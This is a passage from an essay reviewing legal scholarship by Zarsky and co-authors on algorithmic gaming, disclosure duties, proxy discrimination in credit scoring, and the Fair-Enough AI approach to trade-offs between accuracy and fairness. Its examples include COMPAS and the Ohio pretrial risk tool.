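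The law hinders gaming where institutions depend on honest information, for example by punishing lies on tax returns and in court. It can also remove the reason to game, as the Affordable Care Act does by barring US health insurers from charging sick people more. Patients then gain nothing by appearing healthier than they are. The lotteries that Zarsky studied with Perry work in a similar way, because a random draw doesn't rely on an estimate that people could manipulate.

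Bambauer and Zarsky mainly ask lawmakers to say openly which values they are putting first. Doing so would improve many debates, but it would do little to help a legislator decide whether a tax authority should publish its 8 per cent limit.

### Does disclosure really lead to gaming?

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They challenge the claim, which companies and governments often make and some legal scholars repeat, that algorithms must stay secret to prevent gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky had thanked Cofone and Strandburg for help with their own article.

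The tax example supports much of their criticism. To game the model, evaders must know which fact matters, be able to change it easily and still keep their hidden income. Disclosing the exact limit on donations makes this possible, whereas disclosing a list of datasets or an error rate does not. Some of the cases that Bambauer and Zarsky call gaming are also debatable, such as that of people who start using credit cards and paying them off on time before applying for a mortgage. A year of punctual payments is hard for an unreliable borrower to fake, so the record may give the lender accurate information.

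The criticism is strongest against blanket secrecy, which Zarsky did not defend in either article. *Transparent Predictions* already distinguishes disclosures that help evaders from those that hardly do. *The Algorithm Game* gives many examples of gaming but does not measure how often disclosure causes it, so it offers limited support to an agency that wants to keep everything secret.

Disclosure can also have nearly the opposite effect. Bauer and Gill (2023) found that when people learned an algorithm's score for them, their behaviour moved towards the score even though it was wrong, making the prediction partly self-fulfilling. If the same happens with taxes, telling the carpenter that she has a high fraud score could make her more likely to commit fraud, while telling her about the duplicated donation would not.

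### Disclosure duties in credit scoring

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already imposes a limited duty of this kind on credit scoring by requiring disclosure of the four leading factors that counted against a person. Bambauer and Zarsky note that this information can help people game their scores, but the Act also makes gaming harder by letting lenders obtain credit reports drawn from many sources, so lenders need not rely on what applicants say about themselves.

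In the European Union, the GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Bambauer and Zarsky observed in 2018 that in practice this right often had to be balanced against trade secrets, but that the risk of gaming rarely received attention. In February 2025, the Court of Justice strengthened the right in its ruling on the refused phone contract by requiring an intelligible explanation. In credit scoring, a good explanation need not help applicants much in gaming the system. An applicant who learns that missed payments lowered her score can raise it by paying on time, which is what the lender wants.

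## When automated decisions are unfair

An applicant may understand why a bank refused her a loan and still have good reason to call the refusal unfair. Suppose the bank marked her down for living in a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The bank never recorded her ethnicity, but she may still have been refused because of it.

### Deleting the protected trait

Zarsky worked on this problem in a Dutch research project, listed in his biography on the Federalist Society's website as "Data Mining without Discrimination". The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research funded the project, which was due to run for a year from October 2009. Zarsky's colleagues were Bart Custers and Bart Schermer, from the law faculty at Leiden, and Toon Calders, a computer scientist at Eindhoven. The team wanted to know how far they could build legal and ethical rules into data mining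 software, and tested their ideas on data from police and justice departments.

Custers (2013), in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, reports that the software still produced patterns that might discriminate, even after the obvious step of deleting gender, ethnicity and nationality from the data. This result encouraged the team to continue beyond the planned year.

Deleting a fact such as race from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other facts can stand in for it. Custers gives the example of redlining, the old practice of marking neighbourhoods on a map and refusing to do business there, which shut out Black residents of American inner cities. A data mining program can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

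In an invented example, past loan officers gave every minority applicant 20 points fewer than an equally reliable majority applicant. Minority applicants make up 90 per cent of applicants in one postcode and 10 per cent elsewhere, so applicants from that postcode lost 18 points on average and everyone else lost 2. A model trained on the officers' scores without data on ethnicity will deduct 16 points from anyone who lives in that postcode, including the few majority residents.

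If the bank includes ethnicity in the training data, the model can assign the 20-point deduction to ethnicity and none of it to the postcode. The bank can then drop the deduction when it scores new applicants. In *Using Sensitive Personal Data May Be Necessary for Avoiding Discrimination*, Zliobaite and Custers (2017) used standard regression models to show that builders need sensitive data to make sure a model does not discriminate, although nobody needs the data once the model is in use. This creates a difficulty for data protection law, which tries to keep companies from holding such data.

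The project led to a book, *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2012), which Zarsky edited with his three colleagues. In a joint chapter, *The way forward*, the editors argue that restrictions imposed in advance, such as access controls, anonymity and fixed purposes, increasingly fail. The project focused instead on how people use data, as Zarsky had in 2004. But its finding shows that a rule on use needs careful wording. A rule that only forbade the bank to consider ethnicity would not help our applicant, because the bank already does not consider it.

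### Sorting the objections to credit scoring

Credit scoring became Zarsky's main test case. In 2013 he sat on a conference panel about algorithms in finance with Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar and one of the best-known critics of scoring. According to *Occupy algorithms* (2013), Pasquale argued that the financial industry had abused algorithms to justify arbitrary practices and evade regulation. A year later Zarsky published *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, a reply to an article by Pasquale and Danielle Citron. Zarsky accepted that scoring raised many concerns about discrimination, but he opposed abandoning it because careful scoring might even reduce discrimination.

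He then set out a general framework in *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, volume 41, January 2016). It classifies complaints by the type of problem and its source. The problem may be inefficiency, meaning that the system gets people wrong, or unfairness. The source may be automation, because people have little part in the decision, or opacity, because secrecy or complexity hides how the system works. These distinctions matter when choosing a remedy. If a bank publishes its scoring formula, the system becomes less opaque but no less automated. Adding a human reviewer who cannot understand the score makes the system somewhat less automated but leaves it about as opaque as before.

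According to John Danaher's summary for the IEET, Zarsky considers the complaints about efficiency relatively weak. Errors in the data may cancel out across many cases, and a bank employee's personal impression of a borrower might be less accurate than the score. People could also check their own files, although many already have that right and do not use it. But errors cancelling out across many cases does not help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt. Nor do errors cancel out when most of them are in the same direction, as in the postcode example.

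Complaints about fairness are harder to answer. Scoring may move wealth from customers to the bank, for example if the bank uses scores to design a loan that looks attractive to struggling borrowers but mainly benefits the bank. Scoring may also favour rich customers, who are better able to game it. However, automation could make lending more equal by removing loan officers who prefer people like themselves.

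Scoring may also harm protected groups, and the remedy depends on the cause. In Danaher's summary, the law should ban scores that use race explicitly. If the designers' prejudices have shaped the system, outsiders need to examine how the designers built it. If nobody knows why a disparity exists, researchers have to study the results. The ban would need an exception for using race to build and test a model, or it would prevent the correction that Zliobaite and Custers recommend.

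Two objections to automated scoring remain even if no group loses out. The scores may be arbitrary, with two people who seem identical getting opposite results. Scoring may also fail to respect people's autonomy, because it uses data they never really agreed to share in a process too complex for them to take part in. Zarsky thought the autonomy objection was the hardest to resolve and called such concerns "inescapable" once an institution chooses complex algorithmic analysis.

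### Two applicants on either side of a limit

Zarsky returned to arbitrary results with Jane Bambauer and Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Princeton, in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022). They ask whether something has gone wrong when a slight difference between two people leads to very different treatment.

Their opening example uses the rules of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a real tool for deciding who can go free before trial. Two neighbours have both lost their jobs, and the police arrest them on the same day for the same nonviolent crime. Each gets two points for unemployment. One woman gets another point because she moved house in the past six months; her neighbour, who moved in a month earlier, does not. Two points count as low risk and three as medium risk, so one woman goes home and the other may stay in jail. The rules are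 not hidden, and the women are of the same race, age and religion, so the usual complaints about secrecy and group bias do not apply.

It can be hard to tell whether an automated decision is unfair. In an invented example, a bank refuses loans to anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 5 per cent. Two applicants have the same income, savings and debts, but one has been in her job for 23 months and the other for 24. The bank's model estimates their risks at 8 and 4 per cent, so the bank refuses the first and lends to the second.

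Suppose the model learned from only 25 past borrowers with 23 months in a job, two of whom defaulted, and 25 with 24 months, one of whom did. A single default accounts for the gap. The bank then checks thousands of newer loans and finds that 4 per cent of borrowers in each group default. The model has *overfitted*, meaning that it treats a chance pattern in its training data as a general rule, so the first applicant should get her loan. Bambauer and colleagues say that designers should remove such gaps and routinely do.

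Suppose instead that the model learned from 10,000 borrowers in each group, that 800 and 400 of them defaulted, and that newer loans show the same difference. Perhaps employers in the area can dismiss staff easily only in their first two years. The extra month then predicts a real difference in risk. If the bank smoothed out the gap by giving both women the average risk of 6 per cent, it would refuse both, and the second would lose a loan that the evidence supported. Bambauer and colleagues warn that automatic smoothing can introduce unfairness in this way. Still, 92 of every 100 people like the first applicant would have repaid, and she can hardly be expected to accept a difference of one month as a satisfying reason for refusal.

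Sometimes the limit, rather than the model, causes the problem. If the model's estimates for the women were 5.1 and 4.9 per cent, it would rate them almost equally, but the bank's yes-or-no rule would approve only one of them. The bank could instead offer the first woman a smaller loan or a slightly higher rate.

Bambauer and colleagues conclude that institutions should look for and investigate these jumps, but should not always remove them. In 2014 Zarsky found some concerns about discrimination outside protected groups relatively easy to resolve, but by 2022 he and his co-authors were much less confident that unfairness between similar individuals had a simple solution.

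### *Fair-Enough AI*

*Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) begins with a court choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk from Black and male defendants. Option B spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them. Option C is as accurate as A and spreads its errors as evenly as B, but needs more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky ask which tool is fairest, and whether all three might be fair enough.

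Bambauer and Zarsky complain that lawmakers do not say which goals should take priority. The European Union's 144-page AI Act requires accuracy, privacy, comprehensibility and protection against bias, but does not rank them. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) also sets no priorities. Bambauer and Zarsky call this abdication. It leads to what they call ad hoc criticism, because a regulator who has set no priorities can always find some way in which a system looks unfair. They cite a medical review that criticised one set of heart-risk scores for steering Black patients towards lower-risk treatment and, in the next paragraph, another set for steering them towards higher-risk options. Each criticism was reasonable, but a designer who read both would not know what to do.

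In the article, Bambauer and Zarsky use existing law and research, rather than a new experiment, to write a checklist for the person in charge of AI ethics at a company. The first question is whether the institution should sort people at all. It could avoid the drawbacks of prediction by using a queue or a lottery, as the United States does for some visas. This makes sense when candidates hardly differ, or when the available measures of merit are too unreliable to separate them. A company selling prediction software has little reason to suggest this option, which is close to Zarsky's earlier work with Perry.

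If the institution does need to sort people, the checklist covers five kinds of unfairness: inaccuracy, bias, disproportionality, manipulability and opaqueness. Bambauer and Zarsky count accuracy as part of fairness because an inaccurate system treats equally deserving people differently, whereas some computer scientists treat it as a separate goal that competes with fairness. Bambauer and Zarsky's view is sensible when applied to people the system misjudges. It is also convenient for businesses, since a lender that earns more by putting accuracy ahead of equality can say that it has merely chosen one kind of fairness over another.

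Their account of bias is the most detailed part. They separate four kinds, which can require incompatible remedies.

*Biased errors* fall more heavily on one group. In their example, a program predicts mathematics test scores that are 2 points too low for girls and 0.3 points too high for boys. The program may have seen too few girls during training, or its designers may have barred it from using gender. Letting it use gender could correct the error, but American companies take a significant legal risk if they include a protected trait, even to make a system more equal.

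*Biased treatment* can follow from scores that are equally accurate for everyone. The standard case is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants who had not reoffended. If judges had detained everyone with a medium or high score, they would have detained the Black defendants in this group at almost twice the rate of the white ones. Yet a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both races.

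Both findings can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Two groups each have 100 defendants. The first has 60 people with high scores and the second has 20, and everyone else has a low score. In both groups, police later rearrest half of the people with high scores and a tenth of those with low scores. In the first group, 66 people are not rearrested, and 30 of them (45 per cent) had high scores. In the second, 82 are not rearrested, and 10 of them (12 per cent) had high scores. The score is equally reliable in both groups, but the first has far more people with high scores, and mistakes about those people lead to jail.

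Bambauer and Zarsky suggest milder consequences for middling scores. On COMPAS's ten-point scale, a judge might release people who score 1 to 4, set bail at 5 or 6, order electronic monitoring at 7 or 8, and detain only those at 9 or 10. Most of the harmful errors that ProPublica identified would then lead to bail or monitoring. This would be an improvement, but defendants who cannot pay bail would still stay in jail.

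A *biased objective function* means that the system predicts the wrong thing. One medical program used past spending on patients to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had declined treatment more often, partly for financial reasons, so the program rated them healthier than they were and doctors offered them less care. Predicting illness more directly could make such a program fairer without making it worse in other ways. COMPAS is harder to fix because courts have records of arrests but not of every crime. The missing records also weaken the argument that its scores are unbiased. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, groups with equal rearrest rates can have different crime rates.

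The last kind is *disparate impact* without any of these faults, where groups receive different results. Equalising the results would mean treating people with the same score differently according to their group, which might also be illegal in the United States. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had dropped a promotion test for firefighters after seeing how few minority candidates would benefit.

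On disproportionality, Bambauer and Zarsky return to small changes with large effects. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, challenged a credit card company that set credit limits partly by whether customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops, billiard halls and counselling services. The company settled and agreed to disclose such factors before relying on them. Lowering a customer's limit for visiting a billiard hall looks arbitrary without a plausible causal link to default, even though such visits may well predict it. Bambauer and Zarsky's discussion of manipulability and opaqueness largely follows Zarsky's earlier work on gaming and disclosure.

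### The recommendation and the human alternative

Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish needless flaws from real trade-offs. If a company can make its system more accurate or less biased without much loss of other kinds of fairness, it should, and deserves criticism if it does not. Once no such improvements remain, it should choose its priorities deliberately and record its reasons. Unless the law has already ranked the competing values, regulators should accept almost any conscientious choice. The court could therefore adopt A, B or C, provided it had thought the matter through and no better version was readily available.

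They also want lawmakers to let companies experiment, with some protection from legal risk in exchange for "radical transparency". Utah's "learning lab" does something similar. They expect generative AI to make the disputes harsher, because many more people will rely on models that do not reflect their values and priorities.

They add that critics of an automated system should compare it with the people who would otherwise decide. Studies suggest that judges who depart from risk scores tend to be harsher on Black defendants, and that algorithms used in practice more often reduce bias than increase it. But one study they cite examined a law that made judges consider risk scores, and found that detention fell at first, then the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. The study found no promising reduction in the gap between races.

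### The case for stricter rules

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in its 2023 report for bright-line rules, including outright bans. It warned that companies can comply superficially with procedures such as audits. Bambauer and Zarsky share some of this scepticism but reject the bans. They reply that a ban makes sense only if people agree on which values come first and know that human decisions would be better, and that neither condition is met for most uses of AI.

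This reply is reasonable, but disagreement about values is also a reason not to leave the choice to developers. Under the "fair enough" standard, a software company may settle a question that elected lawmakers have avoided, and the defendants harmed by its mistakes have no say. Written reasons help only if someone outside the company reads them and can object. Bambauer and Zarsky also assume that automated judgement is legitimate in principle, which some supporters of bans dispute.

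A more damaging objection challenges the supposed conflict between accuracy and fairness. It comes from an article praised in a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work. The conflict may exist for a model that is as accurate as possible, but nobody has the time, money or computing power to build one. Developers stop when a model is accurate enough for their purposes, and they could have trained many others.

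Suppose a bank's model is right about 90 per cent of applicants but refuses 30 of every 100 minority applicants who would have repaid. With another month of work, the bank might find a model that is just as accurate but refuses only 15. If most real systems can be improved this way without losing accuracy, conscious choices between values will matter less than a duty to keep looking for a better model.

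Bambauer and Zarsky partly answer this, since they would criticise the bank for any flaw that was "reasonably discoverable" and cheap to correct. But they do not say how long the bank must search, or who should have to show that a better model exists. A rejected applicant could not show this, because she lacks the data and the means to train a rival model. The standard would be considerably stronger if the bank had to show that it had looked for a better model.
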